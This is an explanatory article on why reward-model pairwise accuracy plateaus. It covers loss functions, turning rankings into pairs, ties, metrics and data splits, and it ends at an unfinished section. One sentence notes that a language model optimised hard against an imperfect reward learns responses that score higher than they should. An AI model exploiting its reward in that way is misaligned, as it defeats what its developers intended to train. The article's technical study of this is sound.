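# Why preference models trained on ranked responses stop improving in pairwise accuracy

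## What a preference model learns and what a plateau looks like

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. To train it, people or AI models compare several responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. Training then adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Developers do this in the later stages of building an AI assistant, after a language model has learned to continue text and follow instructions. They use comparisons because nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The preference model extrapolates from these choices to responses that no one has compared.

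A preference model is usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out labelled pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher reward. Accuracy tends to rise quickly and then level off well below 100%, often early in training. The cause of the plateau determines whether the developer should change the optimiser settings, clean the labels, buy more data or leave the model alone.

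### What the reward is for

The simpler use of a preference model is to select a response. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is usually called best-of-N sampling, the term used in Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The language model writes a response, the preference model supplies the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model drifted from its starting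 point, because a model optimised hard against an imperfect score will learn to write responses that score higher than they should.

### From a language model to one number

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one, the hidden state. Its last layer, the unembedding, turns that vector into a score for every token that might come next. To make a preference model, the developer removes this last layer and puts a linear layer with a single output in its place. In the standard design that Lambert sets out, the network reads prompt and response together and the linear layer takes only the hidden state at the final token, since a model that reads left to right has seen the whole response only there. With $h(x,y)$ for that hidden state, given prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

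$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

The vector $w$ and the constant $b$ typically add a few thousand parameters to a network with billions. Training usually also adjusts the existing network, or small matrices added inside it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used added matrices with a model of about a billion parameters and trained about 22.5 million, or 2%. Ouyang and colleagues used preference models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

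### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The data contain no rewards, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

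Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so one writes $p = e^{r}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the difference $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ is the reward margin. The Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the annotator made:

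$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. This description is exact because the rewards enter the loss only through their difference. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, and that amount can vary from prompt to prompt because both responses in a pair share a prompt. The constant $b$ also cancels, so training on this loss never changes it.

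A reward of 3.1 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the training data include no direct comparison between a 3.1 on one prompt and a 1.4 on another. This allowed Ouyang and colleagues to shift all rewards before reinforcement learning so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

Some values, worked from the formulas, show how the loss behaves:

| Reward margin | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Loss | Order correct? |
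|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | no |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.313 | no |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | tie |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | yes |

The middle row is where training starts. A model that gives every response the same reward has a margin of 0 on every pair, and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so its loss is $-\ln(1/2) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Its accuracy is 50% under the definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which counts a tie as half a correct answer. A real model starts with random values in $w$, so its first rewards differ slightly and it orders about half the pairs correctly by luck, with a loss still close to 0.693. (Large random rewards would push the average loss above that figure, because the loss rises faster on the wrong side of zero than it falls on the right side.)

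The table also shows why loss and accuracy can change by very different amounts. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while loss also depends on its size. When the margin on a pair rises from 1 to 3, the loss falls by more than four fifths, but accuracy stays the same because the order was already right. When a margin rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.744 to 0.644, but the pair changes from wrong to right.

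### Where the comparisons come from

In many datasets, annotators compare two responses at a time. Showing them more responses per prompt takes less work per comparison, because they read the prompt once and each extra response adds several comparisons. A full ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Multi-response datasets differ considerably in who judges the responses and how much information each judgement includes.

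For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to rank responses to some 33,000 training prompts. The prompts came from users of OpenAI's API and from the contractors themselves. Ranking the responses to a prompt gives an order for every pair of them, which picking only the best response would not.

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model instead of contractors to judge responses. The researchers took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers showed it all four responses at once because scoring them separately lets the standard vary between calls. They report 340,025 pairs. Six pairs per instruction would have made 383,802,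 and tied scores probably account for much of the difference.

To find disagreement, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and steered many of their conversations towards values and controversial subjects. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a score, which participants didn't see. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt. Participants then continued with their favourite and rated two of its responses at each turn. These two responses are more alike than responses from different models, and their scores are closer.

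Community Alignment tries to solve the problem of similar candidates. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that language models sampled in the ordinary way give responses with much the same values, so an annotator with other values has no response that reflects them. They therefore instructed one model to write a set of responses representing diverse values. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 choices, each among four responses. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which is rare in such data and useful for measuring disagreement. The annotators marked only their favourite, so, as Verhoeven and colleagues point out, the order of the other three is unknown and each choice gives three ranked pairs instead of six.

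| Dataset | Collected by | Responses per prompt | Judges | Judgement recorded | Pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT rankings | Ouyang and colleagues | 4 to 9 | about 40 contractors | ranking | 6 to 36 |
| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | 4 | GPT-4 | scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects | up to 6 |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | up to 4, then 2 | 1,500 participants | score from 1 to 100 | up to 6, then 1 |
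| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 3,603 annotators | best of four | 3 |

Published counts are therefore not always directly comparable. Community Alignment's 233,319 "comparisons" are choices among four responses, which would make roughly 700,000 pairs, whereas the UltraFeedback figure already counts pairs.

### A run that stalls at 72%

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a developer has 10,000 prompts with four responses each. Annotators have ranked each set of four from best to worst, without ties. Each ranking gives six pairs. If the order is A, B, C, D, the pairs are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The developer trains on 9,000 prompts, which give 54,000 pairs, and holds out the other 1,000 with all their responses, which give 6,000 pairs.

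Training starts with a loss near 0.693 and an accuracy near 50%, and both improve at first. Held-out accuracy reaches 72% early on and stays there, which means the model orders 4,320 of the 6,000 held-out pairs as the annotators did. The training loss keeps falling because margins on the training pairs continue to widen, but this doesn't improve the ordering of responses to new prompts.

A plateau here is a stretch of training over which held-out accuracy does not rise by more than its measurement error. The term also applies when adding data or parameters produces no such rise, as when a developer doubles the dataset, retrains and gets 72% accuracy again.

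The accuracy in the example is typical. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.4% for preference models tested on labelers whose rankings were in the training data, and 69.6% on other labelers. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter preference model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and other data, scored between 65.2% and 74.0% on four sets of human comparisons.

Some plateaus are much higher. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on language models for Cantonese, reports two runs that trained a language model directly on preferences, with no separate preference model. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 98.5% accuracy on validation pairs after 14% of one pass through the data, and the remaining 86% added only 0.7 points. The pairs were easy because in 88.1% of them only one response contained a block of reasoning, so checking for that block would have been enough to rank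 most pairs correctly. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, trained on data where only 1.3% of pairs had this cue, and it levelled off at 92.6%. The runs differed in both model size and data, so the comparison is loose, but the larger model's lower plateau suggests that the level depends heavily on what is in the pairs.

A plateau also differs from a decline. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained preference models for three passes over PRISM and Community Alignment, validation loss and accuracy were best after the first pass, and longer runs did substantially worse. A developer who looks only at the final result could mistake this decline for a plateau.

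Several things could hold the example at 72%, and more than one may be at work in the same run:

- The developer may have turned the rankings into pairs, or grouped the pairs into batches, in a way that wastes information or encourages memorising.
- The held-out set may be too small, or too unlike the training prompts, for a real improvement to show.
- Annotators disagree with one another, and 72% may be close to the highest accuracy that any model could reach against their labels.
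- A fault in the optimisation, such as a badly chosen learning rate, may have stopped the model short of what the data could teach it.
- The model may be overfitting, that is, fitting the training pairs in ways that do not carry over to new prompts.
- Some recorded preferences may be wrong, at random or in a consistent direction, and the model may have learned the errors.
- The dataset may be too small or too uniform, or the underlying language model too weak, to separate the pairs that remain.

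## Turning a ranking into training pairs

The annotators in the running example ranked four responses to each prompt, but the Bradley-Terry loss takes two responses at a time, so the developer has to break each ranking into pairs. The way they do this affects how soon the model overfits and what it learns.

A full ranking compares each of the $K$ responses with the $K-1$ others, so its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs overlap heavily. Four responses form six pairs. If each pair were judged separately, the results could come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, but a ranking allows only 24, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. The developer's 54,000 training pairs therefore provide much less evidence than 54,000 separate judgements would.

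### Keeping a prompt's pairs in one batch

A network scores a batch of examples, computes their average loss and adjusts its parameters once, then moves to the next batch. One pass through all the data is an epoch. Ouyang and colleagues found that the preference model for InstructGPT overfitted within a single epoch when they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together and split them into batches.

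After shuffling, the pairs that contain a given response usually land in different batches. One epoch then updates the parameters on that response up to $K-1$ times (three in the running example, eight with nine responses). Ouyang and colleagues' model tended to overfit after one epoch, and they concluded that repeating responses within an epoch also caused overfitting. A plausible mechanism is that training on "A over B" raises the reward for A's exact text, so when "A over C" comes up later, the model can lower its loss by recognising A, without learning what makes A better.

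To fix this, they put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, so each response contributes to only one update per epoch. If all four rewards start equal, each pair pushes one reward up and another down with the same force. A gets three pushes up, B gets two up and one down, C gets one up and two down, and D gets three down. These add up to a single update in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −3.

Grouping also saves computation, because the network scores each response once and reuses the reward in every comparison. In the running example, this takes 36,000 forward passes per epoch instead of 108,000. Ouyang and colleagues report that validation accuracy and loss both improved a lot, but they don't say by how much.

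Each batch held 64 prompts with four to nine responses each. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so a batch gave up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. They trained for one epoch, or just over 500 updates for 33,000 prompts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 0.000009 and fell to a tenth of that. Changing it by up to 50% made little difference, whereas extra epochs quickly made validation loss worse. The 175-billion-parameter model they decided against was less stable but might have reached a lower validation loss.

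In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained preference models at Tencent on rankings made by GPT-3.5. They also found that models overfitted easily when the pairs were shuffled, and grouped the pairs by prompt. They collected nine responses per prompt, but memory limited each processor to one prompt with five responses, which gives ten pairs. They trained for four epochs and report a best development-set accuracy of about 85%, so one epoch is not a universal limit, though the best result may have come before the end of training.

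*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project on Chinese preference models, used a looser rule. All the responses to a prompt go into the current batch if they fit, and any excess goes into later batches. No response appears twice in an epoch, but the model never compares responses in different batches. If a batch has room for only three of a prompt's five responses, the split leaves 3 pairs among those three and 1 between the other two, so training skips 6 of the 10 pairs. Wen and colleagues accepted this loss to reduce the risk of overfitting.

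The evidence for grouping is mostly these teams' experience, since neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues published figures for the shuffled runs. The problem is still easy to check for. A training script that stores one pair per row and shuffles the rows will use each response in several updates, even if it is set to run for one epoch.

### Which pairs to use and how to weight them

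A developer can train on every pair from a ranking, only the pairs of adjacent responses, or only the best response paired with the worst.

| Pairs used | Four responses | Nine responses | Training pairs in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 36 | 54,000 |
| Adjacent | 3 | 8 | 27,000 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 1 | 9,000 |

Adjacent pairs are enough to reconstruct the ranking, but annotators are least reliable on them. Suppose the four responses have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. An annotator comparing two neighbours would pick the worse one 27% of the time, since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Comparing the best and worst responses, which differ by 3, they would pick the worse one 5% of the time. Training only on the best and worst responses therefore gives cleaner labels, but it ignores the middle two and mostly teaches large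 differences. A model could learn these well and still be poor at ordering the middle two. Using all pairs is a sensible default because it covers both small and large differences, and grouping removes most of the extra computation.

The next choice is how much each pair counts. For a prompt $x$, Ouyang and colleagues' loss is an average over its pairs:

$$L(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \succ j} -\ln \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

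Every prompt then has the same weight, however many responses it has. If the developer averages over all pairs in the dataset instead, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four. That is probably too much, because the 36 pairs overlap more than the 6 do. Nine responses can come in 362,880 orders and four in 24, and identifying one order takes about 18.5 bits in the first case and 4.6 in the second. By that measure the longer ranking holds at most about four times as much information. In the running example every prompt has four responses and no ties, so the two weightings give the same result. (The same choice comes up when averaging accuracy over held-out prompts.)

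### Ties and partial rankings

Rankings often leave some pairs unordered. OpenAI encouraged its labelers to tie responses of similar quality, and Ouyang and colleagues then dropped the tied pairs from training. This is simple but discards the information that the two rewards should be close. An alternative is to train the model to give each response in a tied pair a one-half probability of being preferred, using the loss $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(-m)$, where the margin $m$ is the difference between the two rewards. This loss is lowest when $m = 0$.

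Dropping tied pairs makes more sense when a tie means that nobody knows the order. For maths and multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check each final answer against a reference. They ranked correct answers above wrong ones, then had GPT-3.5 order the correct ones by their reasoning. They left the wrong answers tied and computed no loss between them, because they didn't trust GPT-3.5 to order them sensibly. If three of nine answers are correct, this leaves 21 of the 36 pairs.

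Contradictions between annotators also produce partial rankings. Wen and colleagues gave annotators five overlapping groups of three responses to compare, with different people judging different groups. The combined judgements could contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Their algorithm treats each judgement as an arrow between two responses, merges the responses in any cycle it finds into one tied group, and repeats until no cycles remain. They found that the original judgements conflicted with the resulting rankings at rates of 20% to 22% for human annotators and 26% to 32% for GPT-4o.

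No set of rewards can satisfy a cycle of three preferences, because the three margins add up to zero. If the developer leaves cycles in the data, training pushes the three rewards in each cycle closer together, and the average loss on those three pairs can't fall below 0.693, the same loss as for a model that gives every response the same reward.

### The probability of a whole ranking

A developer can also skip the pairs and train on the ranking as a unit. The usual tool is the Plackett-Luce model, which, according to *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025), Plackett and Luce introduced independently. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as selection from a shrinking pool. At each step, the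 probability of choosing a response is its strength $e^{r}$ divided by the total strength of the pool. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}},$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. As *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) points out, adding a constant to every reward again changes nothing.

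Take responses A, B, C and D with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their strengths are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368.

| Choice | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A from all four | 7.389 / 11.475 | 0.644 |
| B from B, C and D | 2.718 / 4.086 | 0.665 |
| C from C and D | 1 / 1.368 | 0.731 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.31, so the Plackett-Luce loss is 1.161. Of the six pairs, three have a margin of 1 (a loss of 0.313 each), two have a margin of 2 (0.127 each) and one has a margin of 3 (0.049), so the mean pairwise loss is 0.207. The two losses are on different scales, so the lower pairwise loss doesn't mean that the pairwise model fits better. If all the rewards were equal, the Plackett-Luce loss would be $\ln 24 = 3.178$ and the mean pairwise loss would be 0.693.

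The two losses also adjust the rewards differently. The pairwise pushes are symmetrical, as shown above, but Plackett-Luce, starting from equal rewards, pushes A up by 0.75, B up by 0.42, C down by 0.08 and D down by 1.08. D gets the largest push because it stays in the pool for all three choices and loses each time, whereas A is only in the first.

If annotators chose as Plackett-Luce assumes, both losses would recover the same rewards given enough data, but training only on adjacent pairs would not. For example, with three responses of strengths 2, 1 and 1, the strongest would beat each of the others at odds of 5 to 3 in adjacent pairs, when the true odds are 2 to 1.

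Evidence on which loss works better is mixed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises two comparisons. Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can in theory reduce the number of samples Plackett-Luce needs, but in their experiments, splitting the rankings into Bradley-Terry pairs was faster and performed better. Xu and Kankanhalli studied preferences that are almost certain, where a small change in one probability can cause large changes in others. They proved that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley-Terry, though both are affected. Neither result gives much reason to expect that switching losses would change the 72% in the running example.

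### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, the ratio between the probability of choosing one response and that of choosing another doesn't depend on which other responses are available. In both models this ratio is $e^{r_i - r_j}$, which depends only on those two responses' rewards.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this fails for text, using guesses at a person's favourite pet. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. If "feline" is added as a third option and all three words have equal rewards, the model gives each a third of the choices. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, so "dog" should keep its half while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

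This can put rewards in the wrong order. In another of their examples, 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. The annotators see three candidates, two of the popular kind and one of the other. People who prefer the popular kind split evenly between its two versions, so the candidates get 30%, 30% and 40% of first choices. A model fitted to these figures gives the less popular response a reward higher by $\ln(4/3) = 0.29$. Without the duplicate, the popular response would have the higher reward, by $\ln(3/2) = 0.41$.

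They then tested this on a small language model, PaLM 2 XXS, with a single prompt: "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. In one, each query had one response from each model, and in the other, each had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 replaced human annotators and picked a favourite response to each query. Each time, they instructed it to prefer either a concise answer (30% of the time) or an informative one (70%). In both training sets, it chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time.

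On 1,000 test pairs, the preference model trained on two responses per query was right about 70% of the time, roughly what it would get by always preferring GPT-4's response. The model trained on four responses per query was right less than 50% of the time and tended to give GPT-3.5's responses the higher reward.

The reversal occurred because GPT-4 wrote 75% of the candidates but got only 70% of the choices, so each of its responses won less often than the GPT-3.5 response did. If the simulated annotators had chosen GPT-4 more than 75% of the time, the fitted rewards would have been in the right order. Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results, but the experiment they present uses only one question, with a very clear split between two styles.

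The loss matters even more. Xu and colleagues trained on the single chosen response, with the loss

$$-\ln \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

which is only the first step of Plackett-Luce. They didn't train on full rankings. Their example with three candidates shows what would happen if they had, assuming that people rank near-duplicates in random order. The values below are worked from the formulas:

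| Annotators record | Loss | Lead of the popular response | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | Chosen response against all | −0.29 | wrong |
| Best of three, as two pairs | Bradley-Terry | −0.29 | wrong |
| Full ranking, as three pairs | Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | right |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 0.69 | right |

A full ranking corrects the order because everyone who likes the popular kind places both versions above the other response, so the duplicates no longer split the vote. Plackett-Luce still overstates the lead, since 0.69 corresponds to a 67% preference and the true figure is 60%. The Bradley-Terry loss on all pairs recovers the 60% exactly.

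Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice among several responses into pairs might be more robust, but warn that it could have other flaws. In this example it doesn't help at all, because a win for the minority response produces two pairs in its favour, one for each rival, while a win for a popular response produces two pairs of which only one is against the minority response.

The developer in the running example has full rankings and trains on all pairs, so this problem is unlikely to explain the 72%. The risk is greater with best-of-four data such as Community Alignment, although Zhang and colleagues reduced it by asking for responses with diverse values. In a large dataset, the problem would probably reverse rewards only on prompts with several near-identical candidates, and so lower the plateau by a few points rather than push accuracy below 50%. A developer with such data can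 check for this by collecting new pairwise comparisons on those prompts and measuring accuracy on them separately.

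## Measuring pairwise accuracy

The 72% in the running example summarises 6,000 comparisons, and choices in the calculation can move it by more than most changes to the model would. If $m_i$ is the reward margin on pair $i$, the accuracy over $N$ labelled pairs is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m_i > 0] + t\,\mathbf{1}[m_i = 0]\Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is the credit for a tie. The developer has to choose $t$, which pairs to test, and how much each pair counts.

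### Tied rewards

Even after the developer removes the pairs that annotators tied, the model may give both responses in a remaining pair the same reward.

Published definitions treat tied rewards differently. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for preference models, requires the preferred response to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as wrong ($t = 0$). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives a tie half credit. Some definitions count a tie as right, and some software leaves ties out. The table applies each rule to two invented models. One orders 70 of 100 pairs correctly, gets 20 wrong and ties on 10. The other gives every response the same reward.

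| Treatment of ties | 70 right, 20 wrong, 10 tied | Same reward for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 70% | 0% |
| Half right | 75% | 50% |
| Right | 80% | 100% |
| Left out | 78% | undefined |

Giving ties half credit is the best default because a model that can't tell responses apart then scores the same as one that guesses. Reporting the number of ties is also useful.

TRL, a widely used training library, has changed how it treats ties. In a test that Hugging Face wrote for a version in use by June 2025, one right pair, one wrong pair and one tie give an accuracy of 0.5, with a warning that the tie was ignored. The current documentation, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, defines accuracy as the proportion of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, so a tie counts as wrong and the same three pairs would give 0.33. LLaMA-Factory, another training library, also counts ties as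 wrong, according to a copy of its code on Hugging Face.

Limited numerical precision makes exact ties between rewards more common. Many training runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about eight binary digits. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/64 apart, so rewards of 3.104 and 3.112 both round to 3.109. Between 16 and 32, the spacing is 1/8. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the rewards, so a model with rewards around 20 can be just as good as one with rewards around 3 but produce many more ties.

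If the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 72%. Rounding would then tie about 0.5% of pairs if the rewards were near 3 and about 4% if they were near 20. About half of those pairs were in the right order before rounding, so counting ties as wrong would lower measured accuracy by 0.3 points in the first case and 2 points in the second. The final layer has to run in float32, a 32-bit format, because converting the rewards to a more precise format afterwards doesn't restore the differences lost to rounding. TRL loads models in float32 by default but has settings for bfloat16. It also has an optional penalty that keeps rewards centred around zero, where the spacing is finer.

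### What a training library logs

By default, the TRL library does not evaluate on held-out data during training, so the accuracy it logs comes from the training batches. Each logged value averages the last ten updates, with eight pairs per processor in each update, or 80 pairs in total on a single processor. At a true accuracy of 72%, 95% of values based on 80 pairs would fall between about 62% and 82%. A curve this noisy can't show whether accuracy has stopped rising, so the developer needs to turn on evaluation and test the full held-out set at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters).

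By default, the library also drops any pair in which the prompt plus either response exceeds 1,024 tokens. If this filter applies to the held-out set, a prompt with four responses loses three of its six pairs when one response is too long, and five when two are. The reported accuracy then covers mostly short responses, and two runs with different limits are tested on different pairs.

### Averaging over pairs or over prompts

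Measured accuracy also depends on whether pairs or prompts are weighted equally, as the training loss does. Suppose a test set has two prompts. One has nine responses, and the model gets 18 of the 36 pairs right (50%). The other has four responses, and the model gets all six pairs right (100%). Pooling the pairs gives 24 out of 42, or 57%. Averaging the two prompts' accuracies gives 75%.

Pooling estimates accuracy on a randomly chosen pair, while averaging by prompt estimates it for a randomly chosen prompt. The average by prompt is usually closer to what the developer wants to know, because users send prompts, and the number of responses per prompt depends on how the data was collected. But a prompt with one remaining pair can only score 0% or 100%, and it counts as much as a prompt with 36 pairs. In the running example, every prompt has six pairs, so both averages are 72%, but they can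 differ once a length filter or tied labels remove some pairs.

### Best of four and exact order

With full rankings, the developer can also check whether the model gives the highest reward to the annotators' favourite, or whether it reproduces the entire order. Guessing does worse on these stricter tests. With four responses, it picks the favourite 25% of the time and gets the exact order 1 time in 24, or 4.2%.

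Suppose annotators ranked the responses A, B, C, D. The table compares two models' orders with that ranking.

| Measure | Chance level | Model order B, A, C, D | Model order A, D, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 83% | 50% |
| Best of four | 25% | wrong | right |
| Exact order | 4.2% | wrong | wrong |

Only the model with chance-level pairwise accuracy on this prompt finds the best response. Best-of-four accuracy is therefore also worth reporting if the developer plans to use the preference model to select responses. It is less precise than pairwise accuracy because each prompt gives one result instead of six. With 1,000 prompts and a best-of-four accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 points.

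Zhou and colleagues built a test of this kind from lists with one winner and at least two losers. A model passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. Models scored about 17.5 points lower on this test than on pairs, partly because random guessing succeeds less often on lists. In the helpfulness part of the benchmark, for example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.1% on pairs and 62.7% on lists. Its pairwise score is 56% of the way from chance to perfect. Its list score is 44% of the way if every list had two losers and 50% if every list had three. Adjusting for chance could therefore remove most of the 15-point gap, depending on the length of the lists.

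Some papers report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. When there are no ties, the share in the right order is $A$ and the share in the wrong order is $1 - A$, so

$$\tau = A - (1 - A) = 2A - 1.$$

An accuracy of 72% corresponds to a τ of 0.44. The two measures carry the same information, so τ will level off at the same point in training.

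### Which pairs are in the test

Accuracy depends heavily on how far apart the tested responses are. Grouped by rank gap, the number of places between the two responses in the ranking, the 72% in the running example could break down like this:

| Rank gap | Held-out pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,920 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,540 | 77% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |
| All | 6,000 | 4,320 | 72% |

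The same model would score 86% if the developer tested only the best response against the worst, and 64% if the developer tested only neighbours, meaning responses ranked next to each other. Some of the difference comes from the less reliable labels on neighbours. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier work that found annotators agree less often on these pairs.

Developers often change the mix of gaps between paired responses when they prepare data. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses from one stage of training, and the developers of Qwen2 paired the most preferred response with the least preferred. A held-out set taken from data like this would be easier than one containing every pair. To keep their benchmark difficult, Zhou and colleagues instead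 left out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 or more on a five-point scale and balanced the number of pairs across gap sizes.

Two accuracies are therefore comparable only if the test pairs have similar rank gaps. Reporting accuracy for each gap shows whether they do, and can also show progress that doesn't appear in the total. If accuracy rises by two points on neighbours and falls by two on wider gaps, the total stays at 72%. The same rank gap can mean different gaps in quality when rankings differ in length, because neighbours in a ranking of nine are usually closer in quality than neighbours in a ranking of four. If annotators also gave scores, score gaps are easier to compare.

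Overall accuracy can also hide differences between subjects. Zhou and colleagues tested models on 49 kinds of request. On helpfulness, the best models were fairly consistent across tasks. On harmlessness, some models exceeded 70% accuracy on sex-related requests while others did worse than guessing, and every model was weak on privacy and intellectual property. Among the ten best models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57. Shen and colleagues found that adding training data raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often left scores on the categories of RewardBench, another benchmark, unchanged or lower.

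### Splitting the data by prompt

Held-out accuracy is meant to estimate how well the model ranks responses to new prompts, so no held-out prompt should appear in training. The developer in the running example therefore holds out whole prompts.

It is easy to split the data incorrectly because TRL expects each row to contain a chosen response and a rejected one. A developer may convert the rankings into 60,000 rows and then hold out a random 10% of them. Nearly every held-out pair would then have other pairs from the same prompt in the training data. Those pairs can reveal the answer. If four responses are ranked A, B, C, D, then "A over B" and "B over C" together imply "A over C". With 90% of pairs in training, both are there 81% of the time. "A over D" can be inferred from several combinations of pairs, and at least one full combination is in the training data 97% of the time. The order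 of two responses ranked next to each other can't be inferred this way.

Averaged over the six pairs, the training data already imply the answer to about 43% of the held-out pairs. A model that memorised the training pairs and guessed when they didn't imply the answer would score about 72%, the same as in the running example, even if it couldn't judge responses to new prompts. This leakage also hides overfitting, because held-out accuracy keeps rising as the model memorises, while accuracy on new prompts would have levelled off or fallen.

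Splitting by prompt isn't always enough. The same prompt may appear several times in a dataset, sometimes with small changes in wording, and all its copies should go on the same side of the split. So should all the turns of one conversation, because later turns repeat the earlier text. If the model will serve people whose preferences it hasn't seen, some annotators should also be held out. Ouyang and colleagues found that accuracy was 2.8 points lower on new labelers than on those in the training data, a difference that a split by prompt alone would not have shown.

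The developer also needs a third group of prompts if they use held-out accuracy to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest measured accuracy will be about 0.9 points above the average by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint once on fresh prompts removes this bias.

### The error bar

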